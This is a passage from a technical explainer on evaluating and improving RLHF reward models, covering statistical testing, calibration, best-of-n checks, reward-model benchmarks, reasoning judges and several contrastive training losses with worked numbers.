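A few hundred labels can therefore reveal a serious failure, but not a gradual decline of a point or two per round of training.

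A developer who wants to know whether a new training loss helps should test the old and new reward models on the same pairs. This takes fewer pairs than testing each model on a separate set, because the pairs that both models get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose that on 500 pairs, model A alone is right on 40 and model B alone on 20. A's lead is 4 points with a standard error of 1.5, which is fairly convincing. If each model had been tested on a separate set of 500 pairs, the standard error would have been 2.9 points, and the same lead could easily be chance.

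These formulas assume independent pairs, but pairs that share a prompt or a response carry less information than independent ones. The simplest fix is to compute the error by resampling whole prompts, with all their pairs, instead of single pairs.

Noisy labels also make any fall in accuracy look smaller. If each labeller errs independently and equally often on every pair, the 73% agreement rate among OpenAI's labellers implies that each label is wrong about 16% of the time. A true fall of 10 points then appears as 6.8, and the developer needs roughly twice as many pairs to detect it. Taking the majority of three labels per pair reduces the noise, but under the same assumption, the developer can detect falls better by spending that money on single labels for three times as many pairs. The developer still needs a small set of double-labelled pairs to estimate the agreement rate.

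### Calibration

The developer can check the reward model's Bradley-Terry probabilities against the same labels. If the reward model is on average 90% confident about a group of 100 pairs, but labellers agree with it on only 75 of them, it is overconfident by 15 points. The expected calibration error is the average absolute difference between confidence and accuracy over groups of pairs with similar confidence. With 300 pairs in five equal groups, an accuracy of 75% in one group has a standard error of 5.6 points, so the developer can detect only large errors.

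Dividing every score by a constant fitted on some of the labelled pairs can correct general overconfidence without changing any ranking. For the same reason, good calibration is a poor guide to which reward model to use. Wen and colleagues found that the rank correlation between calibration error and the loss in policy quality was only 0.17 for best-of-n sampling and 0.06 for PPO. In the same test, the correlations for plain pairwise accuracy were about 0.64. Calibration is more useful for deciding how far to trust a particular reward gap, for example when choosing which pairs to send to labellers.

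### The best of n responses

Ranking accuracy gives every pair the same weight, but optimisation depends mostly on the responses with the highest scores. A reward model may rank most pairs correctly and still put a bad response at the top. To check for this, the developer runs best-of-n sampling with n set to 16 or 32 and measures the quality of the selected responses. A program can measure quality on prompts with checkable answers. On other prompts, people can compare the selected response with a randomly chosen one.

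Suppose a random response is correct on 40% of prompts, at least one of 16 responses is correct on 80%, and the reward model's pick is correct on 60%. The reward model then achieves half of the possible gain over random choice. Wen and colleagues use the same ratio for trained policies, and their upper limit is a policy trained directly on the "true" reward.

It helps to plot the quality of the response a reward model selects against the number of candidates, n. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) did this for n up to 32. On a set of programming problems, quality fell for many reward models as n grew, which is overoptimisation without any training. A curve that keeps rising up to n = 32 gives only limited reassurance, because choosing the best of n changes the policy by a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 2.5 for n = 32, and reinforcement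 learning can change it more.

### The trained policy

The last test is to train a policy against the reward model and have people judge the result. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists the drawbacks of this test. Training is expensive and noisy, and the outcome also depends on the algorithm and its settings, so a bad policy doesn't prove that the reward model was bad. The test also relies on people's approval, which the reward model learned to predict. If labellers approve of confident mistakes both in the training data and when judging the policy, the test won't reveal the problem.

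Frick and colleagues ran this test with nine public reward models. For each of 8,000 prompts, a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters wrote 16 responses, and each reward model selected the best one and a worse one. They then trained one copy of the Llama model on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a policy to favour chosen over rejected responses without reinforcement learning. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes, which gave the nine policies ratings from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the original model. Four of the nine rated slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated policy.

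### How benchmarks test generalisation

Because few developers can afford such an experiment, most rely on public benchmarks. These test whether a reward model generalises to prompts and responses from sources it presumably didn't train on, but they can't test how well it ranks responses from a particular developer's policy.

RewardBench pairs each prompt with a chosen and a rejected response, covering chat, reasoning and safety. Many of its chat prompts come from existing language model evaluations. RM-Bench also uses pairs of responses, in areas such as style and safety. The reWordBench benchmark tests how well reward models rank responses after changes such as typos.

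Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark from Frick and colleagues, has two parts. One contains 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena, with responses from 20 language models and votes by 6,120 people. The other contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, and each prompt has 32 responses sampled from the same model. This second part is closer to how a reward model is used in RLHF, where it must distinguish between several responses from one policy, including that policy's natural mistakes. Frick and colleagues mostly left out prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct.

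*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) changed both the prompts and the scoring. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. Twenty language models supplied most of the responses. In five of the six areas, the reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones, so guessing is right 25% of the time. In one of these areas, the researchers added an exact instruction to each prompt, such as answering without the letter u, and used programs to check which responses obeyed it. The sixth area, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well there if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the differences among right answers' scores are small compared with the gap between right and wrong answers.

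Reward models score about 20 points lower on average on *RewardBench 2* than on the first *RewardBench*. The table shows results for two dedicated reward models and two general language models that Malik and colleagues prompted to act as judges.

| Model | Focus | Safety | Maths | Exact instructions | Factuality | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.2 | 93.3 | 62.8 | 42.5 | 69.9 | 74.1 | 73.1 |
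| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4 | 96.7 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.5 | 88.1 | 89.8 | 61.9 | 75.5 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86.2 | 89.5 | 74.9 | 41.9 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 76.5 |

The second Skywork model had the highest average in the study, 11 points above the first. The two models have the same size and starting model, but Skywork trained the second on a much larger preference set. A version with only 3 billion parameters scored 74.7, which is also above the older 8-billion-parameter model. Other parts of the training may have changed too, but more data does seem to help on new prompts. The mix of data probably matters too. Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models on two preference datasets, and for every starting model, combining the datasets gave a better average than using either alone.

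The gains are uneven. The newer Skywork model nearly always scores an on-topic answer above an off-topic one (the Focus column), but it gives the top score to the response that follows an exact instruction on only 66.3% of prompts. A prompt counts as a failure if even one of the three bad responses outscores the good one, so 66.3% corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of between 66% and 89%, depending on how many bad responses beat the good one in each failure.

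### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts the trained policy

A reward model's benchmark score predicts fairly well how it will perform in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses on seven sets of tasks, including maths, programming and factual questions. The correlation between the models' benchmark scores and the quality of the responses they chose was 0.87.

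Benchmark scores predict PPO results much less reliably. The same team trained policies against 17 reward models, starting from an SFT model that averaged 54.1 on nine evaluations. Very low benchmark scores did predict worse policies, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality, roughly matching a DPO-trained policy that averaged 60.3. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced worse policies than these and often failed to improve the policy at all. They had started from a different language model than the policy, though both language models descended from the same Llama base model. Reward models trained on different prompts from those used in PPO also gave worse results.

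Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own starting model and prompts, since downloading the finished model is riskier. The damage from mismatched prompts fits the coverage bound, but the damage from a mismatched starting model is harder to explain because the bound doesn't depend on where the reward model's weights came from.

Accuracy did better in the experiment with human votes. Frick and colleagues compared a dozen ways of scoring reward models, and pairwise accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes best predicted how people rated the trained policies. The correlation was about 0.77, and rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its weaker categories instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area in which the reward model is weak. Scores on *RewardBench* correlated negatively with the ratings. But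 the experiment had only nine reward models, so the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and Frick and colleagues picked the best predictor after seeing the results. They also trained the policies with DPO on a fixed set of responses, which gives a policy less opportunity than PPO does to find a reward model's mistakes.

Studies disagree partly because they include different reward models. Wen and colleagues found a linear correlation of 0.64 between accuracy and PPO results, using reward models that ranged from clean to heavily corrupted. Among strong models with similar accuracy, other differences matter more. *R-Align* (2026) reports correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 between accuracy and RLHF results on three benchmarks, and on one of them nearly all the reward models had accuracies between 73% and 76%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) claims a significantly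 stronger link to both best-of-n and PPO results than earlier benchmarks have, though it measures how well reward models follow individual users' preferences.

### Reward models that reason before scoring

A generative reward model is a language model that writes its verdict as text, often after writing out its reasoning. Writing out the reasoning lets it work through the steps of a calculation, for example, which a network with a single output has to do all at once. This may help explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the newer Skywork model by 12 points on maths. However, Gemini was 18 points worse at preferring on-topic answers.

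Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, give some indirect support for reasoning. On maths problems, conventional value models got no more accurate as they grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, while those that reasoned first improved with size. They also report that the reasoning models generalised better to new distributions. A value model has a different task from a reward model, though, since it has to predict what a particular policy will do next.

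Generative reward models may be prone to ranking responses correctly for the wrong reasons. *R-Align* compared ordinary accuracy with a score that also reflects whether the written rationale is sound. On one benchmark, this score correlated with the results of RLHF at 0.95, compared with 0.37 for accuracy alone. The comparison included models that the researchers had trained to give better rationales, so it may make their score look better than it is.

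A more accurate reasoning judge doesn't always train a better policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on votes for Reddit stories and treated it as the true standard. They used it to relabel pairs of stories, then trained two kinds of smaller judges on those pairs. One kind gave only a verdict and learned by imitating the labels, while the other reasoned first and learned through GRPO. At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the reasoning judges were more accurate on held-out stories written by people.

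Raychev and colleagues then used the judges to train policies with a form of DPO that keeps sampling new pairs from the current policy. The judge that gave only a verdict produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings, and its average advantage across all eight was 126 Elo points. In five of the eight, the 95% interval for the difference was entirely above zero. A reasoning judge also worked better after 250 steps of its own training than after 300, even though its accuracy rose from 79.2% to 82.3% over those steps.

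It's unclear how much of this lead people would notice. The 32-billion-parameter judge gave verdicts without reasoning and came from the same family of models, as the winning judges did, so it may favor the same kinds of responses. Raychev and colleagues used a second, larger judge to compare the best policies in two of the settings. On the usual Elo scale, the first judge's ratings imply that the policies trained without reasoning should win about 69% and 82% of comparisons. With the second judge, they won 17 of 40 (43%) and 25 of 40 (63%). In the first of these settings, 94% of the stories from the policy that the first judge rated higher opened with the same line.

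The judge's size also mattered. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judges that gave only a verdict, the average rating of each run's five best checkpoints rose from 1467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge to 1513 with 8 billion and 1630 with 14 billion. Reasoning judges improved less consistently with size, and the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one. All these ratings come from the same 32-billion-parameter judge. It agreed with 79% of the votes on held-out stories written by people, but nobody has measured its accuracy on stories written by the trained policies.

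## Adding an unlabelled contrastive loss to reward-model training

When fresh labels show that a reward model misranks a new policy's responses, the developer has to change how the reward model is trained. The first change that Wang and colleagues propose concerns its internal representations. In their ordinary reward models, chosen and rejected responses had very similar representations, and they argue that such a model will struggle to learn which response people prefer. They kept the Bradley-Terry loss and added a contrastive loss that spreads the representations out:

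total loss = L_rm + β · L_cl.

L_rm is the Bradley-Terry loss and L_cl the contrastive loss. The weight β is unrelated to the β that sets the strength of the KL penalty. The contrastive loss ignores the preference labels, so swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in every pair would change L_rm for nearly all of them but leave L_cl the same.

Wang and colleagues tried two contrastive losses, SimCSE and SwAV, and applied them either to the representations of the responses or to the differences between those representations. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for one pass over HH-RLHF, with a batch size of 16. They set β to 1 for SimCSE, 0.1 for SwAV on responses and 0.5 for SwAV on differences.

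### SimCSE

SimCSE comes from work on sentence embeddings, vectors meant to place sentences with similar meanings close together. Gao, Yao and Chen introduced it in *SimCSE* (2021). The network processes every input in a batch twice. Each time, dropout sets a random share of its internal values to zero (5% in the Fudan experiments), so the same text produces two slightly different vectors, h and h′. The loss rewards the network for making these two vectors more similar to each other than to the vectors of other inputs in the batch:

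loss for input i = −log [ exp(cos(h_i, h_i′)/τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(h_i, h_j′)/τ) ].

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The sum runs over every input in the batch, including i. The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar inputs. In a reward model, each input is a prompt with one response, so 16 preference pairs give 32 inputs. For each response, the other 31 inputs serve as negatives, which the loss pushes away from it. These include the other response to the same prompt.

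Dropout matters because it keeps the two vectors from being identical. Gao, Yao and Chen trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on a million Wikipedia sentences and checked how closely the cosines matched people's ratings of sentence similarity. The rank correlation, multiplied by 100, was 82.5 with 10% dropout, 81.1 with 5% and 71.1 with none. When both passes dropped the same values, the correlation fell to 43.6. Editing the text to make the second version worked less well than dropout, with a correlation of 75.9 for deleting one word and 77.4 for replacing a word with a synonym.

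They also found that batch size mattered little, provided they adjusted the learning rate. But they tested only sizes from 64 to 512, so this doesn't show whether 16 pairs are enough.

### Which responses the loss pushes apart

A temperature of 0.05 worked best for Gao, Yao and Chen, and it serves here as an illustration. Take a response whose two vectors have a cosine of 0.9, and consider only one negative, the other response in its pair. If the cosine between the two responses is 0.8, the loss is

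−log [ e^(0.9/0.05) / (e^(0.9/0.05) + e^(0.8/0.05)) ] = log(1 + e^(−2)) = 0.127.

At a cosine of 0.5, the loss is log(1 + e^(−8)), or about 0.0003. The last column of the table gives the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss rises with the cosine between the two responses. A steeper slope pushes the responses apart more strongly.

| Cosine between the two responses | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|
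| 0.95 | 1.31 | 14.6 |
| 0.90 | 0.69 | 10.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.127 | 2.4 |
| 0.70 | 0.018 | 0.36 |
| 0.50 | 0.0003 | 0.007 |

The loss pushes responses apart more than 300 times as strongly at a cosine of 0.8 as at 0.5. If the 30 responses to other prompts each have a cosine of 0.3, together they add less than 0.0002 to the loss. Nearly all the gradient therefore comes from similar responses, which will often be two answers to the same prompt. With a temperature of 1, the loss would differ little between near and far responses, at 0.64 for a cosine of 0.8 and 0.51 for 0.5. In the sentence experiments, raising the temperature from 0.05 to 1 lowered the score from 86.2 to 64.0.

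Early in training, even unrelated texts can have high cosines, because the vectors from a pretrained language model tend to occupy a narrow cone. If all 31 negatives have a cosine of 0.9, the paired response supplies only about 3% of the push, and the loss mostly separates responses to different prompts. Much of this early separation doesn't affect the ranking, because a component that all the vectors share raises every cosine but cancels when the reward model subtracts one response's score from another's. For the same reason, a high cosine between two responses doesn't mean that their reward gap is small.

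Once the unrelated responses have moved apart, the loss concentrates on near-duplicates. This helps when a small difference matters a lot, such as one wrong digit in an otherwise correct calculation, but the loss also separates pairs whose differences hardly matter. The two clarifying questions about a running routine in HH-RLHF, which the Fudan reward models scored almost equally, probably have a high cosine similarity, so SimCSE would push them apart strongly. The loss can't distinguish these two kinds of pair because it has no information about which response is better.

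### SwAV

*Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (Caron, Misra and colleagues, 2020) introduced SwAV, a method for images that groups representations into clusters. SwAV makes two altered versions of a photograph, for example by cropping it differently, and trains the network to predict the cluster of one version from the other. For a reward model, the two versions can again come from dropout.

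The clusters are defined by K vectors called prototypes, c_1 to c_K, which the network learns along with its other parameters. Let z_s and z_t be the vectors of the two versions, scaled to length 1. The predicted probability that version t belongs to cluster k is

p_t(k) = exp(z_t · c_k / τ) / Σ_m exp(z_t · c_m / τ).

The algorithm also gives each version a code q, a set of target weights over the clusters that add up to 1. The loss then swaps the targets, so that each version has to predict the other's code:

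loss = −Σ_k q_s(k) log p_t(k) − Σ_k q_t(k) log p_s(k).

Suppose there are two clusters and version s has the code (0.9, 0.1). If version t predicts (0.7, 0.3), the first term of the loss is 0.44. If it predicts (0.9, 0.1), the term falls to 0.33, its lowest possible value for that code.

The network could solve this task trivially by putting every input in the same cluster. To prevent that, the algorithm chooses codes for a whole batch at once and requires each cluster to receive the same total weight. Within this constraint, it matches vectors to similar prototypes as closely as it can by repeated rescaling. Caron and colleagues found that three rounds of rescaling were enough, and that fractional codes worked better than assigning each image to a single cluster.

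The equal-weight rule causes problems in small batches. For images, Caron and colleagues used about 3,000 prototypes. When a batch was too small to fill them, they added stored vectors from earlier batches while computing the codes. The Fudan settings were 50 prototypes for responses and 20 for differences. If a batch of 16 means 16 pairs, it contains 32 responses, so each of the 50 clusters gets a total weight of 32/50, or 0.64. Unless the implementation also stores earlier vectors, no response can put more than 64% of its weight on one cluster, however well it fits. The limit disappears with 20 prototypes, since each cluster gets a total weight of 1.6.

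SwAV does not directly compare the two responses in a pair. If both fall into the same cluster, the loss does nothing to separate them. This could happen often, because the representation depends on the prompt as well as the response, and the easiest way to group 32 responses may be by topic. Clustering by topic would help the reward model recognise a recipe, but not decide which of two recipes is better.

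### Responses or differences

Subtracting one representation from the other removes whatever the two responses share, including much of the topic. Wang and colleagues tried applying the contrastive loss to this difference because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two responses. Each preference pair supplies two vectors, d = h_c − h_r and its opposite, −d = h_r − h_c. Including both keeps the loss independent of the labels, because swapping the responses gives the same two vectors.

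For SimCSE, this choice changes which vectors the loss pushes apart. The cosine between d and −d is about −1, so they are already about as far apart as possible and, at a temperature of 0.05, contribute practically nothing to each other's loss. The loss therefore separates each difference almost entirely from those of other prompts, whereas SimCSE on responses mainly separates the two responses to the same prompt.

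Applying SimCSE to differences can work against the ranking loss. A reward model ranks a pair correctly if its difference d has a positive component along w, the direction the scoring layer reads, so ideally every d should point at least partly the same way. SimCSE penalises this alignment. Suppose there are 16 pairs, each d has a cosine of 0.9 with w, and the remaining parts are unrelated. The differences of two prompts then have a cosine of 0.81, and the 15 other prompts produce a loss of 1.25. If the cosine with w is only 0.3, the differences have a cosine of 0.09 with one another and the loss is nearly zero, but every pair is still ranked correctly. The two losses can therefore coexist, but SimCSE on differences discourages the network from representing preference as one dominant direction.

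SwAV on differences would ideally group pairs by how their responses differ. One cluster might hold pairs whose first response is more detailed than the second, and another might hold pairs whose first response is more cautious. These clusters are closer to what a reward model needs than clusters of topics. However, the loss does not indicate whether more detail is better, because it puts the opposite difference in a separate cluster and treats the two clusters equally.

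### Why spreading out representations might help

The simplest argument that a contrastive loss improves generalisation is that the scoring layer can use only what the representation contains. If the network discards the difference between a sound argument and a plausible but faulty one, no choice of w can restore it. Training on preference pairs may encourage the network to discard that difference when a cruder feature, such as length, already predicts the labels. A contrastive loss counteracts this by training the network to keep every response distinguishable from the others. Le and colleagues' penalty for moving representations away from the pretrained model had a related purpose, but it favoured features that were already useful in pretraining. SimCSE only trains the network to tell responses apart, which it can do as well by length as by soundness.

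Contrastive training could also change how much the scoring layer relies on each feature, even if none is missing. In the earlier two-feature example, quality and length always rose by 1 unit together in the training pairs. Suppose the network stores length at twice the scale of quality, so the difference between chosen and rejected representations is (1, 2) for every pair. If only the scoring layer trains, starting from zero, gradient descent makes w proportional to (1, 2). The larger scale counts twice, once in w and once in the representation, so quality and length affect the score in the ratio 1 to 4. With that ratio, the reward model misranked the new pair, in which the better response had 1 unit more quality but was half a unit shorter.

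| Scale of quality and length | Resulting weights on quality and length | Gap on the new pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.2 and 0.8 | −0.20 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | +0.25 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.8 and 0.2 | +0.70 |

A loss that evened out the two scales would correct the ranking in the first row. It would also weaken a reward model that already favoured quality, reducing the gap from 0.70 to 0.25. Evening out the scales helps less when there are more irrelevant features. If a third feature, such as the number of bullet points, also rose with quality in training but was half a unit lower in the better new response, a weight of one third on each feature would give a gap of zero.

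Gao, Yao and Chen give some reason to expect this levelling. They show that, with many negatives, part of the SimCSE loss minimises an upper bound on the sum of all the cosines between inputs. When the cosines are positive, that sum limits the largest eigenvalue of the cosine matrix, which measures how strongly one direction dominates the vectors. In their measurements on BERT, training with SimCSE did spread the variation over more directions.

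However, spreading vectors more evenly did not reliably make them better inputs for a linear classifier. This matters for reward models because their scoring layer is also linear. Gao, Yao and Chen froze the sentence vectors and trained linear classifiers on them for seven tasks, such as judging whether a review was positive. Average accuracy was 85.8% with unlabelled SimCSE training and 84.9% with plain averaged BERT vectors. Accuracy fell from 92.8% to 89.8% on identifying what type of answer a question calls for, but rose from 69.5% to 74.4% on recognising paraphrases. Two other methods, which reshape the finished vectors to spread them more evenly, made the classifiers worse. They conclude that good uniformity does not by itself give better vectors for new tasks.

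The evidence from images is more encouraging. With labels for only 1% of ImageNet, a large collection of classified photographs, training with SwAV first and then fine-tuning gave 53.9% accuracy, against 25.4% for training on the labels alone. With 10% of the labels, the figures were 70.2% and 56.4%. But the image network started without any pretraining, whereas a reward model starts from a language model that has already learned from a huge amount of unlabelled text, so another unlabelled loss has less to add.

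The altered photographs also provide information that dropout does not. When a person chooses to count two crops of a photograph as the same, the network is trained to ignore position and framing. With dropout, only identical text counts as the same, so the loss doesn't train the model to ignore length, tone or layout. It treats a careful answer and the same answer padded with two polite sentences as different inputs.

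### What an unlabelled push cannot decide

Swapping the labels leaves the contrastive loss unchanged, so the loss can't favour a reward gap with the right sign over one with the wrong sign. It also doesn't depend on whether the pair should have a gap at all. If someone asks for a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "blue" are equally good answers, but SimCSE pushes their representations apart just as it would for a right answer and a wrong one. One of them then gets a higher score unless the difference between their representations is perpendicular to w.

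In a large network, the contrastive loss probably pushes representations apart mostly in directions nearly perpendicular to w at first. The representation in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model has 4,096 dimensions, and a random direction in that many dimensions has an average cosine of only about 0.012 with w, ignoring sign. Moving two representations apart by one unit in a random direction would therefore change their reward gap by about 1% of the length of w, and would be as likely to reduce a correct gap as to increase it. Any larger benefit has to come through the ranking loss, which can turn w towards distinctions that the contrastive loss has preserved. The preference labels determine the direction of that turn, so their omissions and biases affect it too.

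An advantage of ignoring the labels is that labelling errors cannot distort the contrastive loss, though they can still distort the ranking loss, which determines how the model turns representations into scores.

A developer could also compute the contrastive loss on unlabelled responses from the new policy. This would help the reward model keep telling those responses apart and would adapt it to the new policy. In the Fudan experiments, only the meta-learning step adapted the reward model to new responses.

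A result from supervised SimCSE suggests that it matters which inputs the loss pushes apart. Gao, Yao and Chen used a dataset in which people had written three sentences to go with each original: one that must be true if the original is, one that might be true, and one that must be false. Adding the false sentences as negatives raised the sentence-similarity score from 84.9 to 86.2, but also adding the sentences that might be true lowered it to 85.3. Two responses to a prompt can likewise contradict each other or both be acceptable, and an unlabelled loss pushes them apart in either case. Ranking responses is a different goal from measuring sentence similarity, so the size of the effect may differ for reward models.

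### The evidence from reward models

Wang and colleagues first examined the representations with t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions while keeping near neighbours close. Chosen and rejected responses overlapped less in the plot after training with SimCSE. This is only weak evidence of better ranking, because the loss spreads responses out by design and t-SNE does not reliably preserve distances between groups. The plot also pools responses to different prompts, whereas the reward model only has to rank responses to the same prompt. Chosen and rejected responses can therefore overlap in the plot even when every pair is ranked correctly. For example, a reward model might score the chosen and rejected responses 5 and 4 for one prompt, and 1 and 0 for another. It ranks both pairs correctly, though the rejected response in the first pair scores higher than the chosen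 one in the second.

They then trained policies with PPO and found that training was steadier with the contrastive reward models, even without a KL penalty. This is a demanding test, because without the penalty only PPO's limit on each update slows the policy's drift. Steadier training is useful in itself, but it could have causes other than better rankings. For example, adding a contrastive loss may change the size of the reward gaps, and therefore the strength of the updates. The learned score can also rise smoothly while the policy is overoptimising it.

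Comparisons of the trained policies are the most direct evidence of quality. Wang and colleagues describe the policies trained with contrastive reward models as "slightly better" than the baseline, with SimCSE on responses doing best. That fits the geometry, since this variant pushes hardest to separate the two responses to one prompt, but it may also be luck. Detecting a true win rate of 55% with 80% probability takes about 780 comparisons, not counting ties. If four equally good variants were each tested on a separate set of 100 prompts, the one that scored highest would appear about 5 points better than it really was, on average.

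Even a clear improvement would not show which part of the method caused it. Dropout can reduce overfitting on its own, and SimCSE runs every response through the network twice. A fair baseline would use the same 5% dropout and two passes but train with only the ranking loss. It would also need softened labels, because Wang and colleagues found that these helped without a contrastive loss.

None of these results measures ranking accuracy on labelled responses from a new policy, which is needed to support a claim of better generalisation. Several members of the Fudan group published a separate paper on the method at EMNLP, *Improving Discriminative Capability of Reward Models in RLHF Using Contrastive Learning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). They combine the ranking loss with an unsupervised contrastive loss, and claim better generalisation, more stable reinforcement learning and better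 final alignment with human preferences. The last two claims concern the whole pipeline, so evidence for them can't replace a test of the rankings.

*Reward-Driven Interaction* (2025) applies SimCSE to a related problem, predicting whether users of a dialogue system are satisfied. The contrastive loss is an extra task that helps the model represent rare utterances, including those garbled by speech recognition. An unlabelled loss has a clearer purpose there because rare utterances have few satisfaction labels, and the loss needs only their text. This argument is harder to make for HH-RLHF, where every response used in the contrastive loss already belongs to a labelled pair.

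Other methods called "contrastive" work differently. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty term to the reward during reinforcement learning and does not change the reward model's representations. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* does change the representations, but uses the preference labels to decide which ones to pull together and which to push apart.

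## Contrastive training that uses labels, goals or edited responses

SimCSE and SwAV push responses apart without using the preference labels, so they can't use which response is better. Other researchers have built information about quality into the contrast, taking it from the labels, from the prompt that each response answers, or from edits that make a response better or worse in a known way.

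### Pulling a response towards its own ending

*Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, from Scale AI, adapts a reinforcement learning method in which an agent learns how likely each action is to lead to a given goal. Here the goal is the later part of a response that people preferred.

For each preference pair, the researchers pick a random token in the chosen response and a later token in the same response. The representations of these two tokens, h_i and h_j, are the positive pair, which the loss pulls together. The negative pair, h_m and h_n, comes from a random token in the chosen response and a random token in the rejected one:

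loss = −log σ(cos(h_i, h_j)) − log(1 − σ(cos(h_m, h_n))).

(The paper omits the minus signs, so minimising the loss as printed would do the opposite.) They add half of this loss to the Bradley-Terry loss.

Suppose a maths problem requires subtraction, and the chosen solution has the word "subtract" where the rejected one has "add". The loss moves the representations of earlier tokens in the chosen solution towards that of "subtract" and away from that of "add". The network computes each token's representation only from the text up to that token, so information about where the solution is heading helps an early representation match a later one. The two could also be similar if both represented only the prompt, but the rejected solution has the same prompt, so the term that moves representations away from "add" penalises this.

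The labels affect only the first term. The second term compares one random token from each response, so swapping "chosen" and "rejected" would not change it on average. The contrastive loss therefore makes the parts of a chosen response more similar to each other and less similar to the rejected one, while the Bradley-Terry loss still determines which response scores higher. The contrastive loss has no temperature, so it doesn't concentrate on near-duplicates as SimCSE does. It pushes the two responses apart only 11% more strongly at a cosine similarity of 0.8 than at 0.5.

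The main test used 257,584 training pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect solution to the same maths problem. The problems came from the training splits of two datasets, GSM8K and MATH, and the language model Mixtral generated the solutions. The researchers then scored solutions by a different model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, to problems from seven datasets. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn correct solution scores higher than a randomly drawn incorrect one.

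| Test problems | Ranking loss only | With the goal-conditioned loss | With goals from random responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.805 | 0.852 | 0.801 |
| MATH | 0.618 | 0.708 | 0.626 |
| algebra222 | 0.850 | 0.879 | 0.832 |
| GSM-Hard | 0.768 | 0.781 | 0.716 |
| ASDiv | 0.829 | 0.854 | 0.723 |
| MAWPS | 0.775 | 0.819 | 0.760 |
| SVAMP | 0.761 | 0.841 | 0.802 |
| Mean of the last five | 0.797 | 0.835 | 0.767 |

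No training problems came from the last five collections, and the loss helped on all five. In the last column, the goals came from arbitrary responses, often to other prompts, and the average was lower than the plain reward model's. The benefit therefore depends on contrasting two responses to the same prompt.

AUROC only partly measures what RLHF needs, because this test had one solution per problem. It therefore compares scores across problems, whereas a policy learns from differences between responses to the same prompt. A second test is closer to RLHF in this respect, since each reward model picked the best of 50 solutions to a problem. The pick was correct on 84.6% of GSM8K problems with the new loss and 80.8% without it, and on 51.7% and 43.8% of MATH problems. These are new problems from familiar collections, so it is unknown whether the gain in ranking is as large on the other five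 collections.

Over four runs, policies trained by PPO with the new reward model also beat those trained with the plain one, by 1.6 to 5.1 points on the five unfamiliar collections. On three of them, training with the plain reward model left the policy slightly worse than before. Longer training narrowed the largest gap, on algebra222, from 5.1 points to 3.6.

There is less evidence outside maths. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on HH-RLHF improved from 68.2% to 70.5% on held-out pairs, but those pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs.

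As a side effect, the method can give high scores to unfinished responses that look promising. With a linear scoring layer, a partial solution's score correlated at about 0.98 with its similarity to the average ending of a chosen solution. A policy might exploit this by stopping early, but the researchers saw no such behaviour over five passes of PPO. Replacing the linear layer with a small network lowered the correlation to about 0.9 with little loss in AUROC.

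### Pairing responses with the wrong prompt

Both responses in a preference pair are usually on topic, so a reward model can fit the labels while barely using the prompt. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which the chosen response is longer in 80% of pairs. A reward model that only counted tokens would be 80% accurate on this dataset.

Their remedy is to mix responses across prompts. Each prompt keeps its own two responses and receives four more from two other randomly drawn examples. Three rules supply the labels:

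- Between the prompt's own two responses, the original label stands.
- A response to this prompt beats a response to another prompt, even if people rejected it in its original pair.
- Two responses to other prompts tie.

This yields eight pairs of the second kind and six of the third for every original pair, without new human labels. The contrast is entirely in the data, where the on-topic response is the positive and the off-topic one is the negative. The method adds no loss on the representations.

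Liu and colleagues tested this re-pairing on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model that compares two responses at once. Accuracy on *RewardBench* rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. A policy trained by DPO on the new model's preferences had a win rate of 52.5% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, compared with 33.5% for one trained on the old model's. These win rates are adjusted for length, so longer answers alone don't explain the difference. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found re-pairing effective, though its own method trains on adversarial samples, which are responses designed to fool the reward model.

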